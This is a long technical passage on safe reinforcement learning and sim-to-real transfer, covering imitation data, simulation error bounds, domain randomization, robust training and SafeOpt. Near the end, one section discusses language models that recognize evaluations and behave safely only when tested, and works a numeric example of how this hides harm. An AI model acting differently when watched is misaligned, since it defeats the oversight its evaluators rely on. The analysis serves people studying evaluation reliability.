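Continuous actions, such as a steering angle or an infusion rate, are even harder to imitate. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in a stable system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that the theory of Foster and colleagues fits this setting badly because its measures of similarity are too strict. Under such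 a measure, a clone whose dose is always off by a thousandth of a unit does not match the expert at all.

Expert data with good coverage avoids the exponential growth, even in unstable systems. But to get that coverage, someone has to leave the usual path on purpose, which can be dangerous even for an expert.

### When a teacher makes exploration unnecessary

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the first crash in their work on autonomous helicopters. A human pilot was exploring the limits of the aircraft by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges when the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

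Their main result is that after enough demonstrations by a teacher, deliberate exploration is unnecessary. The procedure is as follows:

1. The teacher performs the task many times, while the system records every state and action and computes the teacher's average total reward.
2. The learner fits a model of the dynamics to all the records so far.
3. It finds a policy that is close to the best possible in that model.
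4. It runs this policy on the real system several times and stops if the average reward is about as good as the teacher's.
5. Otherwise it adds the records of the unsuccessful test and returns to step 2.

The teacher's runs make the model accurate in the states the teacher often visits, so the model predicts the teacher's reward correctly. The learner could have picked the teacher's policy, so the policy it chooses does about as well or better in the model. If that policy does clearly worse than the teacher in reality, its predicted reward was too high. This can happen only if the policy reaches states where the model is inaccurate, so the failed test supplies data for correcting the model there. The number of such corrections is limited, so the procedure ends.

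The theorem assumes that the designer knows the reward and everything else about the task except the dynamics. It also requires either finitely many states and actions, or a next state that depends linearly on the control and on known features of the present state, plus random noise. The teacher need not be especially good, because the theorem only guarantees performance close to the teacher's. The proof would work even with bad demonstrations, as long as they pass through the states that some good policy visits.

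The required number of demonstrations is finite but can be impractically large. For the same pump with 24 hourly decisions, each worth a reward of up to 1, the formula requires about 270 trillion days of records to come within 2.4 points of the teacher with 95% confidence. Far fewer may be enough in practice. The formula is more useful for showing how the requirement grows. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) interprets the result to mean that halving the acceptable error takes 8 times as many demonstrations and 32 times as much interaction with the real system.

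The theorem limits how many rounds of testing can fail, but not how badly, and a single failed test could destroy a helicopter. Abbeel and Ng argue only that policies designed to perform well tend to be gentler than policies designed to explore. Of the many dozens of the first kind they had used on their helicopter, none had deliberately jerked it back and forth. This evidence is encouraging but informal. Planning is also risky because a planner picks the actions that score best in the model, and some score well only because the model is wrong. For example, if no nurse ever gave more than 3 units an hour, the model's forecast for 6 units is a guess.

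### Records without failures

Careful nurses seldom let a patient's glucose fall below 70, so their records have few examples of what leads to such a fall. A program trained on them can learn what the nurses usually did, but not how much larger an insulin dose would have been dangerous.

The last moments before a failure can also be misleading. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of staff who stop a robot whenever it is about to hit something. The final recorded state counts as safe because no collision has happened yet. Suppose the robot moves at 1 metre a second and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre a second every second, so it needs half a metre to stop. If the staff halt it 20 centimetres from a wall, the states recorded over the last 30 centimetres all count as safe, even though the robot's own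 brakes could no longer have prevented a collision.

One way to get data on failures is to record them on purpose. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) does this in simulation, with an agent that has to reach a goal without touching an obstacle or a wall. Some demonstrations reach the goal, while others deliberately break the rule. The agent learns a model of the dynamics, a safe set and an estimate of where violations occur from both kinds, and uses all three to restrict its later exploration.

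When the agent steered around a block by setting its velocity, it earned no reward with fewer than 125 demonstrations. When it had to move through a narrow passage between two chambers, it earned none with fewer than 50. When it had to get around the block by controlling its acceleration, it failed with every number of demonstrations tested.

The cause was a shrinking safe set. An agent with too little data often missed the goal, and each round of training on those failures made the set smaller. After 50 updates the set was almost empty, and the agent stayed where it started.

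Quessy and colleagues got around this with "optimistic forgetting", which drops recent episodes from the training data if their return is too low. The first task then needed only 25 demonstrations, and the acceleration task became learnable with 125. These improvements are in return, not in the number of collisions. I would be wary of using the method outside a simulator, because a discarded episode may be the one that shows where the danger is.

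They also compared sources of data, using 200 demonstrations each time, half of them violations. Data from a hand-written controller gave the agent a faster start, but data from a program that had practised a variety of behaviours gave it a larger safe set after 50 episodes of further learning. Producing the varied data took 4 million steps of training, and the program had to start from random positions to collect violations, a method no hospital could use to collect examples of overdoses.

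PROCO, a method by Xue and colleagues, uses written knowledge to make up for most of the failures missing from the records. A language model receives a description of the task and of what counts as unsafe, and it writes a cost function, which is code that marks each state as safe or unsafe. The model is instructed to be stricter than the description, so that states close to danger also count as unsafe. The code must flag all of a small set of real unsafe samples, at most 100, and only a limited share of the safe records. If it fails either check, the language model gets feedback and tries again.

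PROCO also fits several models of the dynamics to the safe records. It runs short simulations from recorded states and keeps those that reach a state marked unsafe. It uses these simulated failures to estimate which recorded states lead to a violation whatever the agent does next, and the policy learns to avoid those states. The strict cost function marks states closer to the recorded ones as unsafe, so the simulations can be shorter and errors in the models have less time to build up.

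The tests covered 17 simulated tasks, with every unsafe sample removed from the training data. Xue and colleagues added PROCO to three existing methods for learning safe policies from records:

| Method | Safe tasks, out of 17 | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0 | 4.44 | 0.36 |
| LSPC alone / with PROCO | 2 / 8 | 6.99 / 1.44 | 0.38 / 0.19 |
| CAPS alone / with PROCO | 1 / 12 | 4.96 / 0.69 | 0.38 / 0.11 |
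| FISOR alone / with PROCO | 0 / 15 | 10.70 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.14 |

The clearest evidence of the problem is in the first row, where cloning from exclusively safe records did not produce a safe policy for any task. PROCO helped a great deal, but FISOR lost nearly three quarters of its reward. The threshold for "safe" is also lenient. A task counts as safe if its average cost is at most 1, which, with the paper's scaling, allows about ten unsafe steps per episode.

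Unlike a careful demonstrator's records, the test data came from runs that broke the rules, with the violations cut out, so they still lead right up to the danger. A careful nurse's records would stop much further from it, and the models would have to extrapolate across the gap. PROCO also covers only dangers that someone has thought to describe. Even for those dangers, real failures were useful, since safety got worse without the checks against unsafe samples and safe records. A hospital might find unsafe samples in its incident reports.

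### Judging the records, and noticing when they run out

The team should first count the independent runs in the records rather than the rows. A month of readings taken every minute has 43,200 rows but covers only thirty days in the life of one patient. Even many runs add little if they are as alike as the kart player's laps. The team should also check which doses the records contain at each glucose level, and especially what happened after glucose had started to fall too low, because the program can't learn recoveries from data that contains none.

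A clean record is also weaker evidence than it looks. If 300 independent days passed without a dangerous low, the team can be 95% confident only that such lows happen on fewer than about one day in a hundred. This bound applies only to the same kind of patient dosed by the same nurses, and the new program will dose differently.

*Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that a learner's performance depends heavily on the quality of its teacher. It also depends on whether the learner can see the information the teacher used. The expert in the Mario experiment was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, while the learner had only the image. Similarly, a nurse choosing a dose knows whether the patient has just eaten. If the records leave out meals, the same reading of 150 comes before a large dose on some days and a small one on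 others, and the clone may learn a dose that is wrong for both.

The conditions under which the records were collected need the same scrutiny. Hospital patients eat at set times and hardly exercise, so their records are a poor guide to dosing at home. The team should also find out whether anyone ended runs early or deleted bad ones.

Testing a cloned policy on held-out records cannot show how it will perform when it chooses the actions, because those records contain only states that the demonstrator reached. When Foster and colleagues trained cloned policies with a squared-error loss, some with roughly the same error on held-out data earned quite different rewards when they were run.

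Abbeel and Ng's argument implies that if the real reward stays well below the model's forecast during use, the policy is probably visiting states that the model gets wrong. A pump can compare each sensor reading with the model's forecast. If readings keep coming in well below the forecasts, such as 85 when the model predicted 110 half an hour earlier, the patient is no longer behaving like those in the records. Other warning signs are a state unlike any recorded one, strong disagreement between models fitted to the same data, and a program that repeats an action without effect, as Mario did against the obstacle.

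Something else then has to take over. It may be another policy learned from records, as in SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, but those records must cover the state in which the policy takes control. The alarm must also sound early enough. Insulin keeps lowering glucose for hours, so a threshold that seems safe from the sensor reading can trigger the alarm too late if the last few doses have yet to take full effect.

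## Practising in simulation first

The nurses' records contain few overdoses, but a program can give a simulated patient as many as it needs to learn from them. A simulator is software that takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Practice in a simulator is harmless and fast. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) ran up to 200 million steps of robot training in under an hour on one graphics card. A pump making one decision an hour would take nearly 23,000 years to make that many.

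The danger is the *sim-to-real gap*, the difference between how the simulator and the real world respond to the same action. Practice makes the first real action safer only if the simulator's error stays within a known limit in the situations the policy encounters. Wendl and colleagues express this assumption as a set of possible worlds. In each one, the response to any action in any state differs from the simulator's prediction by no more than a margin that someone has to specify.

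A stronger version of the assumption is that the margin is zero for everything that affects safety. In *Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Simão and colleagues train a "safe guide" in a simulator and let it collect the first real data for another learner. They assume that any policy that is safe in the simulator is also safe in the real task.

### How small errors in a simulator add up

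The *simulation lemma* turns an error in the simulator into an error in the predicted cost. It compares one policy in two worlds that have the same states, actions and costs, and start in the same state. Each step costs between 0 and 1, and a cost $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is the discount. In every state, the real and simulated probabilities of the next state differ by at most $\epsilon$ in *total variation*, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. Then the real expected cost $J_c$ and the simulated one $\tilde J_c$ satisfy

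$$\left|J_c(\pi)-\tilde J_c(\pi)\right|\le\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, a policy that incurs the maximum cost on every step has a total discounted cost of 100. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the bound is $0.99\times0.001/0.0001=9.9$, so an error of a tenth of a percent in the probabilities can shift the estimate by almost a tenth of that maximum. As with copying errors, an early error can affect every step after it. The discounted number of errors is at most $100\times0.001=0.1$, and each can add as much as 99 to the cost.

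This slightly overstates the problem, because it counts a run that has already gone wrong as able to go wrong again. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, derive the exact worst case, which for known costs is

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}.$$

This gives about 9.0 in the example. The difference matters more for bad simulators. At an error of 1%, the usual bound is 99, which is almost uninformative, while the exact bound is about 50.

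The worst case, restated in terms of cost, needs only two states, well and permanently injured. In the simulator, the patient stays well forever at no cost. In reality, every step carries a 0.1% chance of a permanent injury, after which each step costs 1. The total cost is 0 in simulation and about 9.0 in reality, so a policy with a perfect record in simulation can exceed a real cost budget of 5.

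Checking whether a simulator has left out a danger takes many trials on the real system, which the simulator was supposed to make unnecessary. A tester would have to try the same action in the same state about 3,000 times without an injury to be 95% sure that the chance of injury is below 0.1%.

Simulator errors do no harm in states the policy never visits. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a version of the lemma that averages the error over the states and actions the policy visits in simulation, so a simulator that is good enough for a cautious policy can be useless for a bold one. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) takes Lobel and Parr's result to mean that better analysis won't close the gap, and that improvement has to come from how the simulator is trained.

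### Randomizing the simulator

The most common defence is *domain randomization*. An engineer who doesn't know how slippery a floor is trains the robot on many floors, hoping that the real one resembles some of them. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the quantities the simulator may have wrong and choose a range for each. For the pump, these might be the patient's sensitivity to insulin, the speed of absorption and the size of meals.
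2. Draw a value for each quantity at random, which gives one simulator, and repeat to get many.
3. Run the policy in all of them.
4. Adjust the policy to raise its average reward while keeping its average cost within budget, then return to step 2.

Varying the simulated conditions during training can help a lot. In tests for *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot that used a camera to walk succeeded 90% of the time under altered lighting and camera positions if its training had varied them, and 41% if it hadn't. Nearly all of the gain came from varying the lighting. But *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026), which includes tests on real robots, found that the camera's position and the height of the table mattered most. It is hard to tell beforehand which quantities to vary, and both studies got their best results by varying all the quantities they tested.

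When designers forget to simulate something that matters, they find out on the hardware. *HuMBLE* (2026) trained a policy for a humanoid robot, the Unitree G1. The policy held the ankles stiff, which caused no trouble in simulation, but the real robot often stumbled when a foot landed at an unusual angle. The researchers then added rough ground to the training. With a drug pump, a similar omission could cause an overdose.

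Training over a wider range of simulator settings doesn't help if the simulator leaves out a whole mechanism. As and colleagues trained a simulated race car in a simple model without tyre forces and tested it in a model that included them. The car still exceeded its safety limit when they widened the range of its throttle setting from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, because varying the throttle setting can't reproduce the effects of tyre forces.

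The averaging in step 4 is also a weakness. Suppose a dosing policy leaves half of the simulated patients below 70 mg/dl for 10 minutes a day and the other half, who are more sensitive to insulin, for 50 minutes. The average is 30 minutes, which meets the budget exactly, but a real patient with the higher sensitivity would exceed it by 20 minutes every day.

### Training against the worst plausible simulator

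*Robust training* puts the worst case in place of the average. The designer first chooses an *uncertainty set*, which *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the data. With $\mathcal P$ for this set, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P}J_r(\pi,p)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{p\in\mathcal P}J_c(\pi,p)\le d.$$

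Training alternates between two steps. The algorithm first finds the member of the set with the highest cost under the current policy and the member with the lowest reward, which may be a different one. It then improves the policy against those members. In the dosing example, the sensitive patients now determine whether the policy meets the limit, so it has to change until they too spend no more than 30 minutes below 70.

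The review *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes rougher versions that are easier to run. Some train a second agent to push the robot off balance, and others train the policy mostly in whichever of several simulators it does worst in.

*Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that finding the exact worst case is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no efficient method is known. The problem often becomes manageable if the set is "rectangular", meaning that an imagined opponent picks the worst response separately for every state and action. The opponent can combine these responses into a patient who is very sensitive to insulin at a glucose of 100 and hardly sensitive at 140. Such a patient may not exist, but the policy still has to be safe for one, which reduces its reward.

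Even a large set can leave out the real world. The set in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (2026) contains every model that is within a given total variation of the simulator and gives probability zero to every outcome that has probability zero in the simulator. In the example with the permanent injury, the simulator gives the injury probability zero, so every model in such a set would too. The set would leave out the real world, although the real probabilities are only 0.1% away from the simulator's, and robust training would report a worst-case cost of 0.

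### Adding a penalty where simulators disagree

SPiDR, by As and colleagues, keeps the randomized simulators and adds a penalty for going where they are unreliable. It measures their error with the *Wasserstein distance*, because total variation is too strict for continuous quantities. The Wasserstein distance is how far probability has to move to turn the simulator's prediction into the true distribution. If a simulator always predicts a glucose of 110 mg/dl when the truth is 111, the Wasserstein distance is 1 mg/dl, but the total variation is 1, the worst possible, because the two values never coincide.

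They then bound the real cost by the average simulated cost plus

$$\frac{\gamma L_C}{1-\gamma}\times\text{(average Wasserstein distance along the policy's path)},$$

where $L_C$ is a Lipschitz bound on how fast the expected future cost changes with the state. With a discount of 0.99, an $L_C$ of 0.5 per mg/dl and an average error of 0.1 mg/dl (all invented), the extra term is about 5.

Nobody can compute this distance without real data, so SPiDR uses the disagreement between simulators as a substitute:

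1. Draw a batch of randomized simulators and run the policy in each.
2. At every step, give the same state and action to a further group of randomized simulators and record the next state each one predicts.
3. Add up the variances of these predictions over all components of the state. Call the total $v(s,a)$.
4. Charge the policy $c(s,a)+\lambda\,v(s,a)$ for the step, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.
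5. Train with any algorithm for constrained problems, using the increased cost.

If the penalty is everywhere at least as large as the true discrepancy between simulation and reality, a policy that stays within the budget in simulation also does so in reality. The proof that disagreement among the simulators can be used in place of this discrepancy assumes that reality is close to the mixture of simulators, and it leaves an error term that disagreement does not measure. If none of the simulators model tyre forces, their predictions may agree and still be wrong.

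As and colleagues tested SPiDR on two real machines, with five trials on a fast remote-controlled car and ten on the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. The car's safety limit covered collisions, weighted by energy, and leaving the arena. The Go1's covered steps with any joint in the outer quarter of its range. SPiDR met the limits on both machines, while plain domain randomization met them in simulation but exceeded them by a wide margin on the real machines. SPiDR was also better at the car's task, because the more cautious car stopped overshooting its target. On the Go1, a robust method called RAMU followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed them all. RAMU had trained on a single simulator without randomization, so this result is weak evidence about robust training in general.

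When As and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of training the car with a budget of zero instead of the penalty, the car still exceeded the real limit because the training algorithm never reached a cost of zero.

The weight $\lambda$ is hard to choose. As and colleagues recommend starting on the real system with a large value and lowering it until the measured cost is close to the budget. They argue that the first run is safe if the starting value is large enough, but choosing that value takes some knowledge of how good the simulator is. The later values depend on real runs, each slightly less cautious than the one before.

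### What transfers to hardware, and how to check

When a policy moves from simulation to real hardware, it can lose either its skill or its safety while keeping the other. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026), a wheeled robot reached its goal in 98.3% of simulated runs and 90.0% of 500 real ones. Its safety rate was nearly the same in both, at 99.1% in simulation and 99.2% in the real runs. The policy had trained to keep a wide margin, and the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation.

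*Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) trained a drone in one simulator and then tested it in a more detailed one. A measure of how well the drone followed the commanded speed changed by 13%, but its deepest intrusion into an obstacle's space grew from an average of 0.1 millimetres to 18.8, and the worst was 97. The real drone then flew ten of the 100 test cases, all without intrusion. Ten such flights are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%, so the second simulator gives better evidence of the danger than the real flights do.

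*Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) gives further examples from robot arms. An arm may put objects in the right place while pressing too hard, or call for help correctly but too late. A team that measures only task success after the move from simulation would miss both problems.

Tangri and Calliess propose a test that a policy has to pass before it acts in the real world at all. Their method, Dejavu, needs an older policy that is already running safely:

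1. Train a candidate policy in the simulator and then freeze it.
2. Collect real runs of the older policy.
3. Reweight each recorded cost by how much more or less likely the candidate was to have taken the actions that led to it.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's real expected cost. The bound stays valid however often the team looks at it.
5. Deploy the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise collect more runs or reject it.

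A bad simulator cannot make this test unsafe, but it can produce candidates that need more data to pass or never pass. The lemma can be used to choose how far below the real limit to set the simulated one. If the real limit is 20 and the gap is at most 9.9, a candidate trained to a simulated limit of 5 has a real cost of at most 14.9, which leaves the test a margin of at least 5.1. When random variation between runs is the main obstacle, halving the margin roughly quadruples the number of runs needed.

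The weights in step 3 are the method's main drawback. If the old pump gives 2 units half the time in some state and the candidate always does, a recorded dose of 2 units has a weight of 2. Ten such choices in a row multiply to a weight of 1,024, and a few runs then dominate the estimate. As with the nurses' records, the old pump's runs contain no evidence about doses it never gave. The method therefore suits candidates that stay close to an old policy whose choices already vary, and Tangri and Calliess train their candidates to do so.

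The Dejavu experiments used three simulated tasks, each with a second simulator that was deliberately too optimistic, and allowed up to 10 million steps of "real" data. The chance that any policy in an unlimited series of replacements would have an expected cost above the limit was at most 10%. Dejavu kept within the limit and earned more reward than SPiDR, which was also safe but needed a separate penalty setting for each task. The 10% guarantee assumes that runs are independent and that the world doesn't change, so it would not hold for a patient whose insulin needs shift with illness.

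### Simulators learned from recordings

For many tasks nobody has written a simulator. A neural network can learn one from recordings, and researchers call the result a *world model*. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, use one to train a driver for a car-racing game in which the unsafe area is the grass beside the track. Their method, DROPJ, works as follows:

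1. A network learns to predict the next image from recorded images and actions.
2. A person drives inside the learned simulator for about five minutes, entering dangerous situations on purpose.
3. The person watches pairs of clips from these drives and marks any that are unsafe. If both are safe, the person picks the better one. A reward model learns from the answers, with more weight on those about safety.
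4. In the real game, the agent imagines many sequences of actions, scores them with the reward model and carries out the start of the best one.

A standard algorithm that trained in the real game spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass before it reached its best performance, while the methods that trained in the learned simulator spent none. The comparison isn't quite even, since the standard algorithm was trained to score highly and not to stay off the grass, but it shows how many unsafe steps ordinary trial and error can involve.

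The figure of zero excludes the recordings. To collect them, Kazantzidis and colleagues played 600 episodes in the game that served as the real environment, and 800 in a harder version with potholes and other cars. They drove mostly safely, but some of the unsafe driving was deliberate, to provide examples of danger that careful driving would not. At 1,000 steps an episode, spending even 1% of the 600 episodes on the grass would add up to 6,000 steps. Because the "real" environment was also a game, these steps hurt nobody.

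For real systems, Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest safer sources of data, such as records of past failures, a vehicle that stops against foam barriers, or a robot that drops plastic cups instead of porcelain ones. Where a mistake would be catastrophic, they suggest recording states near the danger but not the danger itself. Fewer recordings may also be enough. With only 25 episodes, the car drove somewhat worse but still surprisingly well, even though the learned simulator could barely reproduce a bend. With 10 episodes, the car could hardly drive.

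Some risks remained after safe training. The agent coped when the researchers changed the colour of either the road or the grass, but did much worse when they changed both, probably because it had learned to tell safe from unsafe by colour. Its safety also depended on the person's answers, and collapsed when more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong.

### Imitation tools for AI agents

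An AI agent, here a language model that acts through tools such as a browser, a shell or a payment system, can practise on imitations of those tools. *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong et al., 2023) introduced an early example, ToolEmu. When the agent requests an action, such as a bank transfer, a second language model writes the reply that the bank's software might give. Another model then judges whether the agent did anything harmful. This lets a team test an agent on a tool without building a working copy of it. Human reviewers judged that 68.8% of the failures ToolEmu found were realistic, and even the safest agent failed in 23.9% of the test cases.

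*AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies domain randomization, a method from robotics, to tool use. It replaces sensor noise with noisy text, faulty motors with temporary tool errors, and visual clutter with irrelevant extra tools. The agent trains on examples with these disturbances as well as on clean ones.

Such training prepares an agent for the disturbances on the list, as it does a robot, but the gap between simulation and reality is harder to measure for an agent. An engineer can compare a simulated joint angle with a real one, but there is no obvious way to measure the distance between a made-up reply from a bank and the reply the bank would have sent. Without that distance, a team has no $\epsilon$ to put into the simulation lemma. Leaving a consequence out of the simulation is worse than simulating a reply clumsily. If the simulated mail server never delivers anything to a real person,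 the agent can send a confidential file to the wrong address and see no sign of harm.

The simulation also has to be isolated from the real world. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had acted on real websites during evaluations.

### When a model recognizes the test

A pump's program receives only a few numbers, so it is unlikely to distinguish a simulated patient from a real one. A language model reads text, and invented company names, tidy folders or a temptation placed too conveniently may reveal that it is being tested. In November 2026, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety report published with the model, described more signs that the model had detected it was being evaluated.

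A clue that appears only in tests breaks a condition of the simulation lemma, which is that the policy meets the same states in simulation and in the real world. The clue is part of the state, so if every test contains one and no real task does, simulated and real starting states never match. Tangri and Calliess's version of the lemma has a separate term for differences in the starting state. In this case that term alone equals the whole scale of 100, so even the best results in simulation put no limit on the real cost.

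A model may recognize only some of the time that it is being tested. Suppose it would cause harm in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes 90% of tests and causes no harm in those. The measured rate of harm would be $0.1\times5\%=0.5\%$, a tenth of the true rate. More tests of the same kind would make the team more confident in this estimate without bringing it closer to 5%.

Once the agent does real work, the team would find about 50 harmful actions in 1,000 tasks, when its tests had led it to expect about 5. Imitation tools that leave out a real hazard would produce the same excess. Replaying the failed tasks on the imitation tools helps to narrow down the cause. If the agent fails again, the original tests lacked those situations. If it now behaves well, something about the imitation changes its behaviour, and the team should stop relying on the test results until it knows what.

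## Starting from settings known to be safe and widening them

A team that cannot rely on its simulator may still know one setting that works. In an invented example, a delivery cart drives towards a wall, brakes as it crosses a line on the floor and measures the gap left when it stops. The setting is the cart's speed at the line. The cart has often stopped safely from 1 metre a second, and the team wants it to go faster without ever touching the wall.

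At that speed the sensor reads a gap of 1.3 metres, with an error of at most 0.1, so the true gap is at least 1.2 metres. The team believes that each extra metre per second shortens the gap by at most 2 metres, which is a Lipschitz bound of $L=2$. No speed within $1.2/2=0.6$ metres per second of the tested one can therefore bring the gap below zero. This extends the safe range up to 1.6 metres per second before the cart has driven at any of the new speeds.

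Each test can widen the range. If the brakes slow the cart by 1 metre a second every second, it needs $v^2/2$ metres to stop from speed $v$, and the line must be 1.8 metres from the wall. A test at 1.6 metres a second leaves a gap of 0.52 metres, and an exact reading extends the range by $(0.52-0.1)/2=0.21$, to 1.81. A test at 1.81 adds 0.03. The range stops growing at about 1.84, although the cart would touch the wall only at 1.90, because the rule allows for a reading that is 0.1 metres too high.

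Now suppose that the brakes are half as strong and the line is 2.3 metres from the wall. The gap at 1 metre a second is still 1.3 metres, but at speeds of up to 2 metres a second, each extra metre a second can shrink the gap by as much as 4 metres. With $L=4$, the measured gap justifies going only 0.3 metres a second faster. If the team still assumes $L=2$ and tries 1.6 metres a second, the cart needs 2.56 metres to stop and hits the wall.

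Even with smaller steps, the team could get very close to the wall before proving that $L=2$ is wrong. If it raised the speed by a tenth at a time, the gaps would be 1.09, 0.86, 0.61, 0.34 and 0.05. Sensor error alone can make two readings differ by 0.2, so only the last reading, five centimetres from the wall, is proof. But the first step already shortens the gap by 0.21, more than the 0.20 the bound allows, and each later step exceeds the bound by more. A team should stop as soon as the raw readings fall faster than $L$ allows, even if sensor error could still explain the difference.

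### SafeOpt

The best-known algorithm that works this way is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. Engineers have used it and its variants to tune robot controllers and deep brain stimulation. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. In the original version, one unknown function $f$ measures both how good a setting is and whether it is safe. For example, $f$ could be a patient's comfort under a treatment, which must never fall below a threshold $h$. Later versions use separate functions for performance and safety.

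SafeOpt models $f$ with a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves. The designer chooses a *kernel* $k(x,x')$, which states how closely the values at two settings go together. A common choice is $k(x,x')=e^{-(x-x')^2/2w^2}$, where the width $w$ sets how far the influence of a reading extends. Before any data arrive, the model expects a value of 0 everywhere, give or take 1. After a reading $y$ at $x_1$ with noise variance $\sigma^2$, its estimate $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ at any other setting are

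$$\mu(x)=\frac{k(x,x_1)}{1+\sigma^2}\,y,\qquad s(x)^2=1-\frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

Close to the tested setting, the estimate is near the reading and the uncertainty is small. Far away, both return to what the designer assumed at the start. SafeOpt turns this prior into a cautious one by judging each setting by a lower bound on its value:

1. Start with the initial safe set.
2. For every setting, compute a lower bound $\ell(x)=\mu(x)-\beta s(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)=\mu(x)+\beta s(x)$, where $\beta$ is a confidence factor. Keep the tightest bounds found so far.
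3. Add a setting $x'$ to the safe set if some $x$ already in the set satisfies $\ell(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge h$.
4. List the safe settings that could still turn out to be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound.
5. List the safe settings that could widen the set, meaning those where a value as high as the upper bound would be enough to add a new setting.
6. Test the setting on either list with the widest gap between its bounds, then return to step 2.

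Suppose $h=0$ and the safe set has three settings. The bounds are 0.9 and 1.1 for A, 0.4 and 1.6 for B, and 0.2 and 0.6 for C, which lies at the edge of the set. Only A and B could be the best, since C's upper bound is below A's lower bound of 0.9. Testing C could still expand the safe set, because if $L=2$, a value of 0.6 there would add every setting within 0.3 of it. SafeOpt tests B first because its bounds are furthest apart. If the result narrows B's bounds to 1.0 and 1.2, C becomes the most uncertain and SafeOpt tests it next. SafeOpt therefore switches from looking for the best setting to expanding the safe set without needing a separate schedule.

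### A confidence factor that nobody computed

SafeOpt's safety depends heavily on $\beta$. A popular variant leaves out $L$ and accepts any setting whose own lower bound is above the threshold. For the cart, with $w=1$ and a noise variance of 0.01, this variant responds to the reading of 1.3 by accepting speeds within 0.58 of the tested one if $\beta$ is 2, but only within 0.08 if $\beta$ is 10.

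A proof that the bounds hold for all settings and all rounds, with probability $1-\delta$, requires a factor such as

$$\beta=\lVert f\rVert_k+\frac{R}{\sqrt\lambda}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\tfrac1\delta\det\!\left(I+\tfrac1\lambda K\right)\right)}.$$

$R$ describes the size of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance used in the model, and $K$ is the table of kernel values between the tested settings. $\lVert f\rVert_k$ is the *norm* of the unknown function, which measures how large and irregular the function is under the chosen kernel. For the cart after one reading, with $R=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the second term is about 4.3. Even if the norm were only 1, $\beta$ would be 5.3, and the acceptable distance would shrink from 0.58 to about 0.22.

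Fiedler and colleagues found that all the implementations they knew of had replaced the proven factor with a rule of thumb, usually a constant such as 2, 3 or 4. To test the effect, they generated 100 random functions with a norm of 10 and drew 10,000 sets of noisy readings from each. With $\beta=2$, the bounds failed to contain the whole function in 27% of cases on average, and this rate varied widely between functions.

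They then ran SafeOpt itself, 10,000 times on each function. On the worst function, 2,862 runs (28.62%) broke the safety constraint at least once. The average over all 100 functions was 3.95%, but a team with a new machine does not know which kind of function it has.

| Version | Runs that never got started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
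| SafeOpt, $\beta=2$ | 1.93% | 3.95% | 28.62% | 88.75% |
| SafeOpt, norm taken as 2.5 (too low) | 3.16% | 0.859% | 13.38% | 88.76% |
| SafeOpt, norm taken as 10 (correct) | 30.40% | 0% | 0% | 82.45% |
| SafeOpt, norm taken as 20 (too high) | 68.34% | 0% | 0% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO | 0.018% | 0% | 0% | 90.90% |

Final performance is the function's value at each run's estimated best setting, scaled so that the safety threshold is 0% and the function's maximum is 100%. The proven factor eliminated violations, but nearly a third of runs could not start exploring, even with the correct norm.

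Setting $\beta$ to a constant such as 2 has worked well in many robot experiments, and where a crash merely wastes a run, engineers can adjust $\beta$ until crashes become rare. Fiedler and colleagues object only to using such constants where no violation is acceptable, because engineers then cannot find a good value by trial and error.

### Why the norm is hard to know

An engineer can often say how far a machine's response may change when a setting changes by one unit. The norm has no such everyday meaning. For example, with a kernel of width 1, a smooth bump of height 1, shaped like $e^{-x^2/2b^2}$, has a norm of 1 when its width $b$ is 1 and a norm of 1.1 when $b$ is 0.8. The norm is about 2.4 at a width of 0.71 and infinite at 0.70, although those two bumps look the same on a graph.

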